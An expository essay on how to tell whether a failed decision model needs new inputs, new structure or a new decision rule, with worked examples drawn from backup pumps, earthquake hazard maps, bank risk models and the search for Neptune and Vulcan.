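# When a decision model fails: correcting its inputs or changing its mathematics

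## The parts of a decision model, and which of them can fail

A decision model is a mathematical description of a choice whose outcome is uncertain. It consists of the available acts, the possible outcomes of each act, the probabilities and values of those outcomes, and a rule for ranking the acts. Engineers use such models to decide how many backup systems a reactor needs, banks use them to price loans, and AI safety researchers use them to judge how much effort a small chance of catastrophe deserves.

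A decision model can fail by making a wrong forecast or by giving advice that seems sound but leads to lost money or lives. Its users can then correct its input numbers or change its mathematics, for example by writing new equations, adding to the list of possibilities or using a different rule for choosing. It is often hard to tell which repair a failure needs, and people who disagree about it are often talking about different parts of the model.

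### Four layers

The *inputs* are numbers and data that come from outside the model, such as a failure rate, a growth rate or a prior probability (the probability someone gives a hypothesis before looking at the evidence). The *structure* is whatever the model fixes before anyone enters a number, including its variables, equations, list of hypotheses and assumptions about which events depend on which. The *probability calculus* is the set of rules for combining probabilities. Chances of mutually exclusive events add, the chances of all the possibilities sum to one, and the chance that two events both happen is the chance of the first times the chance of the second given the first. The *decision rule* turns probabilities and values into a choice.

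The best-known decision rule is to maximize expected utility. A utility is a number for how good an outcome is, or how strongly the chooser prefers it. The expected utility of an act A is

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, P_A(o) is the probability of o if the person does A, and U(o) is the utility of o. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* works the formula through for someone deciding whether to take an umbrella on a long walk. The chance of rain is 0.6. With the umbrella the walker stays dry but has something to carry, which is worth 5 in any weather. Without it there are two outcomes, getting wet (worth 0) and walking dry with free hands (worth 10), so leaving it at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. Five beats four, and a walker who follows the rule takes the umbrella.

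Even this example can go wrong at every layer. If the chance of rain is really 0.3, leaving the umbrella scores 7 and wins, so the fault was in an input. If the walker forgot that a gale can turn an umbrella inside out, the fault is in the structure, and adjusting the 0.6 won't add the missing outcome. If the walker multiplies wrongly, they have misused the calculus, which is not itself at fault. The walker might also accept every number but object to averaging, because they think a soaking before a job interview should be ruled out altogether. That is an objection to the decision rule, though a defender of the rule will reply that the soaking should have had a much lower utility, which would make it an objection to an input.

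Utilities have to reflect how much better one outcome is than another, as well as the order of the outcomes. The encyclopedia's example has a second version, with utilities of 4 for carrying the umbrella, 2 for getting wet and 8 for walking free and dry. The order is the same as before, but leaving the umbrella behind now scores 4.4, against 4 for taking it.

Philosophers who reject expected utility theory also tend to replace or extend one part of it and keep the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's companion entry on rival theories, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), divides the theory into a utility function, a probability function and a norm for combining the two. Critics who believe in infinite or incommensurable values deny that a single real number can represent the value of each outcome. Advocates of imprecise probabilities deny that a single number can represent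 the probability of each event, and defenders of risk aversion object to combining the two by averaging.

### Why events do not refute a theorem

A theorem is a claim that certain assumptions imply a certain conclusion. That claim remains true even if the assumptions don't hold in the world. Einstein (1921) made this point about geometry in *Geometry and Experience*, a lecture to the Prussian Academy of Sciences: "as far as the propositions of mathematics refer to reality, they are not certain". Geometry alone implies nothing about how real objects behave. It can be tested only together with physical laws, a view that Einstein credited to the mathematician Henri Poincaré and thought right in the long run. General relativity led physicists to give up the claim that rigid bodies in space are arranged as Euclid's figures are, but Euclid's proofs remained valid.

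Probability theory is in the same position. Some episodes in physics that look like revisions of it are not. In 1924 the physicist Satyendra Nath Bose, and then Einstein, derived results about light and gases by an unfamiliar way of counting. If two particles are put at random into two boxes and it matters which particle is where, there are four arrangements. The particles share a box in two of them, so the chance of sharing is 1/2. Bose and Einstein counted only how many particles were in each box. That leaves three arrangements, and if those are equally probable, the chance of sharing is 2/3. Both counts obey every rule of the probability calculus, but they differ over which cases are equally likely, which is a matter of structure. According to the *Introduction to Volume 14* of The Collected Papers of Albert Einstein, Einstein told a correspondent, Otto Halpern, that only experience could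 decide between the two counts.

People who propose to "change the mathematics" of a decision model are nearly always proposing to change its structure or its decision rule. Imprecise probabilities come closest to an exception because they don't assign each event a single number, but the usual versions use a set of probability functions, each of which obeys the ordinary rules of probability.

### Two pumps

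An invented example illustrates the choice of repair. A plant has two backup pumps and needs at least one to work whenever the main supply cuts out. Test records show that each pump fails once in 100 demands. An analyst who treats the failures as independent multiplies 1/100 by 1/100 and expects both pumps to fail together once in 10,000 demands. Over enough demands to make luck negligible, both actually fail together about 11 times in 10,000.

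The analyst could keep the multiplication and match the joint figure by raising the failure rate to about 3.3% per pump, the square root of 0.0011. But a pump with that rate would fail about 330 times in 10,000 demands, which contradicts the 100 failures in records that nobody had any reason to doubt.

The analyst could instead change the model's structure by adding a shared cause, such as a flooded room, that knocks out both pumps once in 1,000 demands. If each pump otherwise fails independently with probability 0.009, a given pump fails with probability 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.009, or about 1 in 100. Both fail with probability 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.009², or about 11 in 10,000. The revised model fits both facts and uses the same rules of probability.

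It would be too quick to call the shared cause proven. The new model has two adjustable numbers and there were two facts to fit, so the fit on its own is not much of an achievement. A better test is to ask what would happen with a third pump of the same kind, exposed to the same shared cause. Here are the failures to expect per 10,000 demands:

| | One given pump | Both of two pumps | All of three pumps |
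|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 100 | 11 | none yet |
| Independent, 1% each | 100 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Independent, 3.3% each | 330 | 11 | 0.4 |
| Shared cause | 100 | 11 | 10 |

The two repairs give the same result for the failure that prompted them, but their results for the next case differ by a factor of nearly thirty. They also lead to different purchases. Suppose that losing every pump costs 10,000 units and that a third pump costs 5 units per demand. On the 3.3% model, the third pump cuts the expected loss per demand from 11 units to 0.4, so it is well worth buying. On the shared-cause model, it saves less than one unit, and the money would be better spent on keeping the water out.

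The same arithmetic matters for AI safety, where developers increasingly rely on several imperfect safeguards at once. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) imagines ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if the failures are independent, and once in ten if they are perfectly correlated. An analyst who assumed independence would have to set each technique's failure rate at 79% to get the second figure. No one has measured where real techniques fall between these extremes. Dung and Mai used argument, not experiment, to compare seven techniques against seven possible ways of failing, and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of them, though with notable variation.

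### Theory, model and calculation

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, divide the parts differently. They ask how likely a scientific argument about a catastrophic risk is to contain a flaw in its theory, model or calculation. For an asteroid that might hit the Earth, the *theory* is Newtonian mechanics or general relativity. The *model* applies the theory to the case. It includes the asteroid's position, velocity and mass, as well as decisions about whether to ignore its inner structure or leave out the other planets. The *calculation* derives a number from the model. The theory and model have to be adequate rather than true, meaning that they predict the features that matter as precisely as the purpose requires.

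Risk analysts more often distinguish model uncertainty from parameter uncertainty, which is close to the distinction between structure and input. Ord and colleagues object that this omits failures of the background theory and mistakes in the arithmetic. They cite a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found errors in roughly 11% of the statistical results, mostly from rounding and transcription.

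One example of a failed calculation is the Mars Climate Orbiter, a weather satellite that vanished as it reached Mars in September 1999. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) traces the loss to a file of thruster data in pound-force seconds. The navigators read the figures as newton-seconds, so they underestimated the thrusters' effect by a factor of 4.45. The thrusters also fired 10 to 14 times more often than expected, and small errors built up over the nine-month flight. The craft was meant to pass 226 km above the planet and could not survive below 80 km. About an hour before arrival, the navigators' estimate had dropped as low as 110 km, which was still survivable. Afterwards they redid the estimate with corrected thruster values and all the tracking data, and got 57 km. This is strong evidence for the diagnosis, because correcting the known error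 gives an altitude low enough to explain the loss.

Ord and colleagues' example of a failed model, Castle Bravo, has held up less well. In this test, on March 1, 1954, the United States exploded a thermonuclear bomb at Bikini in the Pacific. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, scientists predicted 6 to 7 megatons and got 15, and the fallout irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese trawler. Ord and colleagues repeat the standard explanation that the designers understood the physics but left out the reactions of lithium-7, a fuel isotope that supplied most of the energy.

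That explanation is false. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, report that modern computer codes at Los Alamos show lithium-7 adding little to the yield, and that colleagues at the Livermore laboratory found much the same with their own codes. The explanation was plausible because the accepted figure for how readily lithium-7 yields tritium, a fusion fuel, had been badly wrong. The figure rose more than sixfold between March and July 1954, but that error wasn't what ruined the forecast. Bates and Chadwick suspect other weaknesses in the calculations, perhaps in the equations describing how the bomb's materials behave under pressure, and concede that the true reason may never be known. Bravo is still good evidence that experts with every incentive to be careful can miss by a factor of two, but it is no longer evidence about which layer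 failed.

### The line between input and structure can move

Ord and colleagues classify the orbiter's failure as a calculation error. For the navigators, it was a bad input, because another team's software gave them a number in the wrong units. Both descriptions are fair, and they differ in whether they count that software as part of the model.

The pump example has the same ambiguity. For two events that each have probability *p*, the chance that both happen is *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*), where ρ is their correlation. Assuming independence sets ρ to zero, but the value based on the plant's records is about 0.1. Someone who had started with this formula would say that an input needed correcting, while someone who had started with *p*² would have to add a term, which changes the structure. Even the corrected ρ does not fully capture the effect of the shared cause, because the correlation between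 pairs of pumps does not determine how often three fail together.

A constant can also be replaced by a distribution. Suppose both pumps have the same failure rate on any given demand, but that rate is 0.9% on 999 demands in 1,000 and 100% on the remaining one. The average is still 1%. This change looks like a more careful treatment of one input, but it produces the shared-cause model. A workable convention is that users are correcting an input if the model they wrote down already had a place for the quantity, and changing the structure if they have to add one.

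Whether an error counts as a failure of theory or of the model also depends on what is known at the time. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. He didn't allow for heat from radioactivity, which nobody had yet discovered. Ord and colleagues call this a failure of theory, and add that the same omission today would be a failure of the model.

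### Predicting and advising

The umbrella calculation has two uses. A shopkeeper might use it to predict how many walkers will carry umbrellas, and a walker might use it to decide whether to take one. The walker's use is normative, meaning that it concerns what someone ought to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also separates prediction from description, since a theory can forecast people's choices correctly without accurately describing how they reach them. Expected utility theory makes faulty predictions about people in many real situations, but the entry notes that this does not settle whether people *should* choose by it. If most walkers leave their umbrellas at home and get soaked, the shopkeeper needs a new model, but the advice to take an umbrella may still have been good.

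Evidence can still count against advice, because most advice depends on predictions. The case for buying a third pump rested on a claim about how often pumps fail together, and the plant's records could disprove that claim and so undermine the case for the purchase. The records alone cannot show whether the owners should judge losses by their average or guard first against the worst one.

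## Telling bad luck from a bad model

A failed forecast does not always mean that the model needs repair. If a forecaster gives an event a 1% chance and it happens, the forecast may still have been right, so rebuilding models after every surprise will make some good models worse. Earthquake hazard maps are a well-documented example. Seismologists have argued since 2011 about whether their maps failed because they were wrong or only because of bad luck.

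A hazard map shows how strongly the ground is likely to shake at each place, and engineers rely on it when they write building codes. The usual kind gives each site a level of shaking that it should exceed on average only once in *T* years, where *T* is the map's return period. If strong shaking arrives at random at a constant average rate, the chance that a site exceeds its mapped level at least once in *t* years is

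p = 1 − e^(−t/T)

A level of shaking with a return period of 475 years has about a 10% chance of being exceeded in 50 years and a 66% chance in 510 years. So even if the map is perfect, about one site in ten should shake harder than its mapped level within 50 years.

### Three earthquakes in low-hazard areas

In *Why earthquake hazard maps often fail and what to do about it*, Stein, Geller and Liu (2012) examined what went wrong when three earthquakes between 2008 and 2011 struck places that hazard maps had shown as fairly safe. The Wenchuan earthquake of 2008 killed more than 80,000 people in China. It occurred on a fault that mapmakers had rated as low hazard because instruments had recorded few earthquakes there. The fault behind the Haiti earthquake of 2010 had a low rating for much the same reason.

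Government forecasters expected an earthquake of about magnitude 7.5 off the Tohoku coast of Japan. The March 2011 earthquake was magnitude 9 and released about 150 times as much energy. Its tsunami poured over 10-metre sea walls, and more than 19,000 people died or went missing. The 2010 national map had put the chance of shaking at level "6-lower" on the Japanese intensity scale, which can damage well-built structures, at less than 0.1% in 30 years, or at most once in 30,000 years. Shaking at that level occurred within two years.

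Stein and his co-authors offered four possible explanations, which overlap: bad physics, bad assumptions, bad data and bad luck. Many seismologists believed that magnitude 9 earthquakes occur only where young sea floor slides quickly under another plate, which ruled them out off Tohoku. The mapmakers may also have assumed that separate segments of the trench would not break together, but five did. Data were limited because magnitude 9 earthquakes happen less than once a decade worldwide, and seismologists have been able to measure them reliably only since about 1950. Traces of a large tsunami in 869 and satellite measurements of strain pointed to the danger, but the mapmakers hadn't yet used them.

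### The case for luck

Geller had already called for Japan to discard the map and the methods behind it. He pointed out that every Japanese earthquake that had killed ten or more people since 1979 had struck where the map showed a relatively low probability. He, Stein and Liu repeated the argument in *Bad Assumptions or Bad Luck* (2011), an opinion piece. Hanks, Beroza and Toda (2012), in *Have recent earthquakes exposed flaws in or misunderstandings of probabilistic seismic hazard analysis?*, replied that the critics had misunderstood the method and confused where earthquakes occur with how strongly the ground shakes. They also defended the maps, as did Frankel (2013) in a comment on the 2012 paper, by arguing that a probabilistic map allows for rare, strong shaking.

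The defence has some merit. A list of places where disasters happened is a biased sample, as Stein and his co-authors conceded, because it leaves out the places where nothing happened. If there are enough low-hazard areas in the world, some will have earthquakes by chance.

Stein and Friedrich (2014) answered that mapmakers undercut this defence themselves, because they usually raise the mapped hazard after a surprising earthquake. A lottery commission expects a few winners and doesn't change the odds when somebody wins. Japan's mapmakers, for example, substantially revised their model of earthquake activity in 2014 because of Tohoku, according to Morikawa, Fujiwara and Miyakoshi (2020) in *Improvements of Models in National Seismic Hazard Maps for Japan*.

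The comparison with lotteries is a weaker criticism than it seems, because a lottery commission designed the draw and knows its odds, while mapmakers have to estimate theirs. They should learn something from each new earthquake, even one that was mostly luck. They can therefore remake a map without admitting that the old one was badly made, though the size of the change shows how much they had trusted it.

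### How far one earthquake should move a forecast

Stein, Spencer and Brooks (2015), in *Bayes and BOGSAT*, worked out a simple case. (BOGSAT stands for "bunch of guys sitting around a table", a common way of choosing numbers that nobody can measure.) Suppose that large earthquakes on a fault arrive at random at a constant average rate. The forecasters' best estimate of the rate is *m*, and their uncertainty about it has a standard deviation, or typical error, of *s*. They describe that uncertainty with a gamma distribution, a standard family of curves for quantities that can't be negative. If an earthquake then occurs only one year after the last, Bayes' rule changes the estimate to

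new rate = (m² + s²) / (m + s²)

The formula is easier to follow if the prior opinion is treated as an imaginary record. A gamma distribution with these values carries as much weight as m²/s² earthquakes in m/s² years. The update adds one earthquake and one year to that record, then divides the first number by the second. For forecasters who start from one earthquake in 50 years, so that *m* is 0.02, the results are:

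| Uncertainty *s* | Equivalent record | New rate per year | One earthquake per |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 16 earthquakes in 800 years | 0.021 | 47 years |
| 0.02 | 1 earthquake in 50 years | 0.039 | 26 years |
| 0.05 | 0.16 earthquakes in 8 years | 0.129 | 8 years |

The confident forecaster barely changes the estimate, while the least confident one now expects earthquakes more than six times as often as before. Neither has made a mistake, because both applied the same rule to the same starting estimate and the same event, and differed only in their earlier confidence. That is a good reason to write the confidence down beforehand, since mapmakers could otherwise decide after the event how surprising it was. *Bayes and BOGSAT* recommends that they publish their parameters with uncertainties.

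This kind of update corrects an input but keeps the model's structure, including the assumption that earthquakes occur at random at a constant rate. Many seismologists instead assume a cycle, in which strain builds up slowly and a large earthquake releases it. On that view, the danger is lowest just after an earthquake, so the same event would be a reason to lower the forecast for the next few years. The available records are usually too short to show which assumption is right.

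Stein, Spencer and Brooks also warned that a map refitted to the last earthquake may predict the next one worse. Raising the hazard on a fault that has just broken improves the forecast if the fault breaks often compared with the period the map covers. If it breaks only once in several thousand years, the new map will overstate the danger there for its whole useful life. They compared the choice to seeing a coin land heads four times in a row, which a fair coin does once in 16 tries. If the coin is fair, someone who concludes that it's biased will describe the past four tosses better but predict the next four worse. Suspecting bias would be more reasonable if there were already grounds to doubt the coin, such as its coming from a magic show.

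It is also a mistake to credit a revised map for matching the earthquake that prompted the revision. Statisticians call this Texas sharpshooting, after the man who shoots at a barn and then draws circles around the bullet holes. Italian mapmakers updated their 1999 map after it missed an earthquake in Molise in 2002, and the 2006 version missed the one in Emilia in 2012. Two misses in different places don't prove much, but they illustrate how little the revision after Molise helped with Emilia.

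### Counting sites instead of disasters

Seismologists can also test a map against the strongest shaking at thousands of sites, most of which never made the news. They first had to find out how well a correct map would do. *Insights into earthquake hazard map performance from shaking history simulations* (Vanneste, Stein and colleagues, 2018) simulated an area's earthquakes and drew its hazard map from the same parameters, so the map was correct by construction. On average the simulated shaking agreed with the map, but individual histories varied widely, and rare large earthquakes produced shaking far above the mapped levels. A surprise like Tohoku can therefore occur even with a good map, so the test is whether the share of sites with such surprises is about right.

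In Japan it was not. Brooks, Stein and Spencer (2016), in *Comparing the Performance of Japan’s Earthquake Hazard Maps*, set the 2008 national maps against a record of the strongest known shaking at each place from 1498 to 2007. For comparison they made a uniform map, with the same hazard everywhere, and randomized maps, which shuffled the published values among the sites. They scored each map in two ways. The exceedance error is the gap between the expected and actual shares of sites that shook harder than their mapped level. The squared misfit is the average squared difference between the mapped level and the strongest shaking at a site. Lower is better for both. Brooks (2019), in *Assessing the Performance of Earthquake Hazard Maps*, gives these scores for the 475-year maps:

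| Map | Exceedance error | Squared misfit |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Uniform | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Randomized | 0.29 | 0.71 |

By the first measure, the one implicit in how such maps work, the published map performed worse than a uniform map, which assigned the same hazard everywhere, and randomized maps, which shuffled the published hazard values among locations. At the 101-year return period, however, the randomized maps did slightly worse than the published one. Adding the shaking from Tohoku reduced the published 475-year map's exceedance error to 0.34, but that was still the largest error of the three.

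The scores don't support Geller's argument that seismologists can't tell the dangerous parts of Japan from the safe ones. The published map underestimated the shaking from Tohoku, but overall it overestimated shaking. Over 510 years, 66% of sites should have exceeded their mapped level, and only 27% did. Giving every site the median value happens to raise the number of sites that exceed their level, which improves the count without adding any knowledge of where the danger is. The published map did clearly better on squared misfit, which depends more on getting the right places.

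The test was also retrospective, using shaking that happened before the mapmakers drew the maps. *Validation of the Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Maps for Japan* (Ishikawa, Okumura and colleagues, 2011) had earlier reported a more favourable result. It compared maps for 30-year periods beginning in 1890, 1920, 1950 and 1980 with the shaking in those periods, and found them consistent.

Thousands of sites also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because one earthquake shakes many of them at once. In an example from Brooks, shaking should have exceeded the mapped level at 471 of 800 sites but did so at only two. If the sites were independent, a gap that large would almost never arise by chance. If the average correlation between them were a little under 0.4, it would arise about 5% of the time. That correlation is illustrative, but it shows that a map that looks clearly wrong when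 sites are treated as independent can be a borderline case when they are correlated.

Short records may also fail to distinguish between maps that differ. *Testing three seismic hazard models for Italy via multi-site observations* pooled about 50 years of readings from 143 stations. The three models performed about equally well in most cases, although their maps look different. At the longer return periods, all three were compatible with the data, which is expected with so few exceedances to count.

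Much of the excess in predicted shaking came from converting between two measures of shaking, rather than from bad luck or bad maps. *Why do seismic hazard models worldwide appear to overpredict historical intensity observations?* (Salditch, Gallahue and colleagues, 2024) reports the same excess in California, Japan, Italy, Nepal and France. Mapmakers work in physical units, while historical records use intensity scales, so comparing them requires a conversion. The usual conversion equations work poorly for very strong shaking. In Northwestern University's *Do earthquake hazard maps predict higher shaking than actually occurred?* (2024), Stein, who had been one of the maps' leading critics, said there now seemed to be "no fundamental problem" with them.

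Lowering the maps' predictions to fit the historical record would have meant correcting maps that weren't wrong. But the 2024 finding doesn't excuse the Tohoku forecast, because its makers had ruled out an earthquake that could happen, and converting units would not have fixed that mistake.

### When bad luck is too unlikely to believe

Some forecasts are so low that luck stops being a serious explanation. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, who divided scientific arguments into theory, model and calculation, also gave a formula for adjusting a risk estimate to allow for the chance that such an argument is flawed. Let X be a catastrophe and A the claim that the argument behind its estimated probability is sound. Then

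P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

where P(X|A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. A risk report supplies only that number. Suppose it is one in a billion. Ord and colleagues put the chance of a flaw at one in a thousand, and the chance of catastrophe if there is a flaw at one in a thousand as well. The second half of the formula then contributes one in a million, so the total is about a thousand times the report's figure.

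One in a thousand is not too high an estimate of how often arguments fail. A statistical model of retractions in biomedical journals implies that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the top ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted.

For ordinary risks, Ord and colleagues accept that doubt about an argument could just as well lower the estimate as raise it. But when the stated chance is one in a billion, almost any alternative is higher. The weak point is P(X|not A), the chance of X if the argument is flawed, because someone who doesn't know what the flaw is can hardly say how dangerous it would be.

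The formula can also be run backwards, after the event. If the catastrophe happens, the chance that the argument was flawed is

P(not A|X) = P(X|not A) P(not A) / P(X)

With the same numbers, that is one in a million divided by slightly more than one in a million, or about 99.9%. The answer depends on how much more likely the flaw makes the event. If the chance of catastrophe given a flawed argument were only one in a million, the two explanations would be about equally likely.

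Tohoku was a less extreme surprise. If such shaking occurred once in 30,000 years, the chance of it within two years was about 1 in 15,000. If giant earthquakes instead struck about every thousand years, roughly the gap between the tsunamis of 869 and 2011, the chance was about 1 in 500. Someone who had thought it 10% likely that the map was badly wrong about this coast should now think it about 77% likely, while someone who had started at 1% should now be at only about 23%.

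These numbers are illustrative, but a starting figure of 1% would have been hard to defend by 2011. The theory that ruled out a magnitude 9 earthquake off Tohoku had also implied a maximum of about magnitude 8 off Sumatra, where a magnitude 9.3 earthquake struck in 2004. Later studies with better data no longer found the pattern behind the theory. A bad model is therefore a better explanation for Tohoku than bad luck, and much of the evidence for that was available before the earthquake.

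Bad luck cannot explain what Goldman Sachs reported in August 2007. Many funds that traded by computer model were losing money together, and the bank's chief financial officer, David Viniar, told the *Financial Times* that it was seeing moves of 25 standard deviations several days in a row. If daily returns followed a bell curve, a loss of five standard deviations would occur about once in 14,000 years of trading, and the chance of a 25-standard-deviation loss on any given day would be about 3 in 10^138.

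Suppose someone had thought there was a one-in-a-million chance that the bell-curve model was flawed, and a one-in-a-million chance of such a day if it was. A flaw would still be about 3 × 10^125 times likelier than bad luck as the explanation. The figure of 25 is best read as a measure of how badly the model fitted.

The size of these losses doesn't identify the fault. If the standard deviation fed into the model was ten times too small, these were losses of 2.5 standard deviations, which occur about once in 160 trading days. Several in a row would still be strange unless large moves come in clusters, which would be a matter of the model's structure rather than its inputs.

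### Choosing the threshold beforehand

Most failures are less likely than a coin landing heads four times, but more likely than a loss that should never happen in the life of the universe. For these, it helps to decide in advance how many surprises are too many. In 1996 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a body of central banks and bank supervisors, made such a rule for banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital to hold against trading losses.

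Every day, the bank estimates a loss that it expects to exceed on only 1% of days. Supervisors count how many of the last 250 trading days were exceptions, meaning days when the bank lost more than its estimate. A sound model should produce two or three. With up to four exceptions, the bank is in a green zone and supervisors take no action. With five to nine, it is in a yellow zone and they normally raise its capital requirement in steps. With ten or more, it is in a red zone, where they presume the model is at fault and raise the requirement by a third. The bank also has to account for its exceptions, and the committee's list of possible explanations includes bad luck, faulty data and an imprecise model.

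The binomial distribution, which gives the chance of each number of heads in a series of coin tosses, also gives the error rates of this rule. If exceptions are independent from one day to the next, a bank's chances of landing in each zone are:

| True rate of exceptions | Green (0–4) | Yellow (5–9) | Red (10 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, as the bank says | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
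| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |

About one sound model in nine lands outside the green zone by bad luck, while a model with a 2% exception rate, twice what it should be, stays in the green zone 44% of the time. Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. If the yellow zone began at seven exceptions, just 1.4% of sound models would leave the green zone, but 76% of models with a 2% rate would stay in it. More data would reduce both errors. Over 1,000 days, a threshold of 15 exceptions would wrongly flag about 8% of sound models and miss about 10% of those with a 2% rate. But collecting that much data takes four years, and by then the bank may be trading different things in a different market.

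The graded zones make sense given these odds. Five exceptions are weak evidence of a bad model, so they bring a modest penalty and some questions, whereas ten are almost impossible to explain by luck.

But that confidence depends on independence, and bad days in markets tend to come together, much as one earthquake shakes many sites. A sound model could therefore have several exceptions in a single bad week. The Basel count also ignores the size of each loss, so a loss one dollar over the limit and a loss of 25 standard deviations each count as one exception. Stein, Brooks and colleagues (2017), in *Assessing how well earthquake hazard maps work*, point out the same problem with the exceedance measure for maps. Shaking can exceed the mapped level at exactly the right share of sites and still be far from the forecast at many of them, so they use the squared misfit alongside the exceedance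 measure.

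## Dividing the blame among assumptions

Forecasters who have ruled out bad luck still have to find the fault in their model. A prediction usually depends on several assumptions, so its failure shows only that at least one of them is false. Philosophers call this Duhem's problem, after the French physicist Pierre Duhem, who described it in the early twentieth century.

Let H be the hypothesis under test, O the prediction, and A the auxiliary assumptions, meaning whatever else is needed to get from H to O. The argument then runs:

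- If H and A are both true, O will happen.
- O did not happen.
- So H and A are not both true.

H, A, or both could be false, and logic alone cannot determine which. With ten separate assumptions, 1,023 combinations of true and false are consistent with the failure. *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes* (Mayo, 1996) quotes Duhem's statement that an experiment reveals an error but "where this error lies is just what it does not tell us". Physicists who blame one assumption are trusting all the others, and Duhem thought their conclusion was only as justified as that trust.

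### Neptune and Vulcan

The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier met this problem twice. He gave the same answer both times and was right once.

In the 1840s Uranus was straying from the orbit that astronomers had calculated from Newton's law of gravitation and the seven known planets. Newton's equations add up the pulls of whatever bodies the astronomer lists, so an undiscovered planet would be a missing input. Le Verrier and the English astronomer John Couch Adams kept the equations and worked out where an eighth planet would have to be. On September 23, 1846, Johann Galle found Neptune within a degree of the position Le Verrier had predicted.

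*A special centennial* (Sheehan and Misch, 2016) describes how Le Verrier turned to Mercury and found that its orbit didn't match his calculations. Mercury's perihelion, the point where it comes closest to the Sun, moves slowly around the Sun. In 1859 Le Verrier calculated that the pull of the other planets should move it by 527 arcseconds per century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), but observations showed 38 arcseconds more. The American astronomer Simon Newcomb corrected the excess to 43 in 1882. At that rate, the excess alone would take about three million years to carry the perihelion once around the Sun.

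Le Verrier again proposed that there was matter astronomers had missed, this time inside Mercury's orbit. At first he preferred a ring of small bodies to a planet, because a planet heavy enough to explain Mercury's motion should have been easy to see during eclipses. Then a country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, reported seeing a small spot cross the Sun in March 1859. Le Verrier interviewed him, believed him and named the planet Vulcan.

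No later observation confirmed Vulcan, the planet proposed to explain the unexplained part of Mercury's motion. After the eclipse of 1878, two American observers reported sightings that together implied four new planets, but they had probably seen two known stars. In 1908, cameras from California's Lick Observatory recorded 300 stars around the eclipsed Sun, all of them already known. In November 1915, Einstein calculated Mercury's motion from general relativity and got the extra 43 arcseconds a century without adding a planet, which showed that the equations had to change and not the list of planets.

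Le Verrier's choice was still sensible. Sober (2004), in *Likelihood, Model Selection, and the Duhem-Quine Problem*, points out that Newton's theory fitted many other observations, and any replacement would have had to fit them too. Much less depended on the number of planets, so it made sense to revise that first. Sober also argues that astronomers could not tell from the two anomalies themselves that Uranus and Mercury would require different revisions.

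### Putting numbers on the blame

Bayes' rule offers a way to divide the blame. Suppose that a scientist gives a theory a probability of 0.9 and an auxiliary assumption a probability of 0.6, and treats them as independent. Together they rule out what the scientist then observes, while each of the other three combinations gives it a probability of 0.05. Multiplying each combination's starting probability by the probability it gave the observation, and rescaling the products so that they sum to one, gives:

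| Theory | Auxiliary | Before | Probability of the observation | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| True | False | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.018 | 0.78 |
| False | True | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.13 |
| False | False | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.09 |

The theory falls from 0.9 to about 0.78, and the auxiliary from 0.6 to about 0.13. The auxiliary takes most of the blame because the scientist trusted it less to begin with. If *t* and *a* are the starting probabilities of the theory and the auxiliary, the theory ends up at

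t(1 − a) / (1 − ta)

The 0.05 cancels out of this formula, so any other value would give the same answer as long as all three combinations shared it.

An astronomer in 1859 could have started from these numbers, with Newton's law as the theory and the absence of unknown matter near the Sun as the auxiliary assumption. The calculation would have wrongly favoured unknown matter, but later evidence could have corrected it. Suppose a search had a 90% chance of finding the matter if it existed, and found nothing. The probability of Newton's law would then fall from 0.78 to 0.36, and the probability that there was no unknown matter would rise from 0.13 to 0.60. A second independent search of the same quality, also finding nothing, would change these probabilities to 0.06 and 0.94. The real searches were less decisive, because clouds and dust spoiled several and astronomers could always suppose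 that the matter was too finely scattered to see.

### Where the probabilities come from

The calculation depends on the three values of 0.05 being equal. If a rival theory had made the observation ten times more likely, the third row of the table would have had 0.5 instead of 0.05, and the probability of Newton's law would have fallen to 0.36 before any search. But nobody had such a theory in 1859, so nobody could say what the third value should be.

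The philosopher Jon Dorling, whose 1979 analysis became the standard example of this method, used unequal values. In his case, a change in the Moon's speed disagreed with a Newtonian calculation, and the auxiliary assumption was that tidal friction was too weak to matter. By Mayo's account, Dorling gave the theory a starting probability of 0.9 and the auxiliary 0.6, but made the observation 50 times more likely if the auxiliary was false than if the auxiliary was true and the theory false. The theory's probability then falls only to 0.897, while the auxiliary's falls to 0.003. As Mayo points out, scientists who swapped the two sets of numbers would blame the theory just as firmly, and the method gives no reason to prefer one set to the other.

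Someone who chooses values like Dorling's, which make the observation 50 times more likely if the auxiliary is false, has more or less assumed from the start that the auxiliary is at fault. In 2001 the philosopher Michael Strevens proposed instead counting the observation only as proof that the theory and the auxiliary are not both true. This leads to the formula above, in which the division of blame depends only on how probable each assumption was beforehand.

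Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman replied in 2005 that this simplification is much stronger than it looks. The algebra supports them, because the formula can hold for both the theory and the auxiliary only if the observation is equally probable under all three surviving combinations, which is rarely true. For example, general relativity makes an excess of 43 arcseconds almost certain, whereas an unknown planet could have produced many other values.

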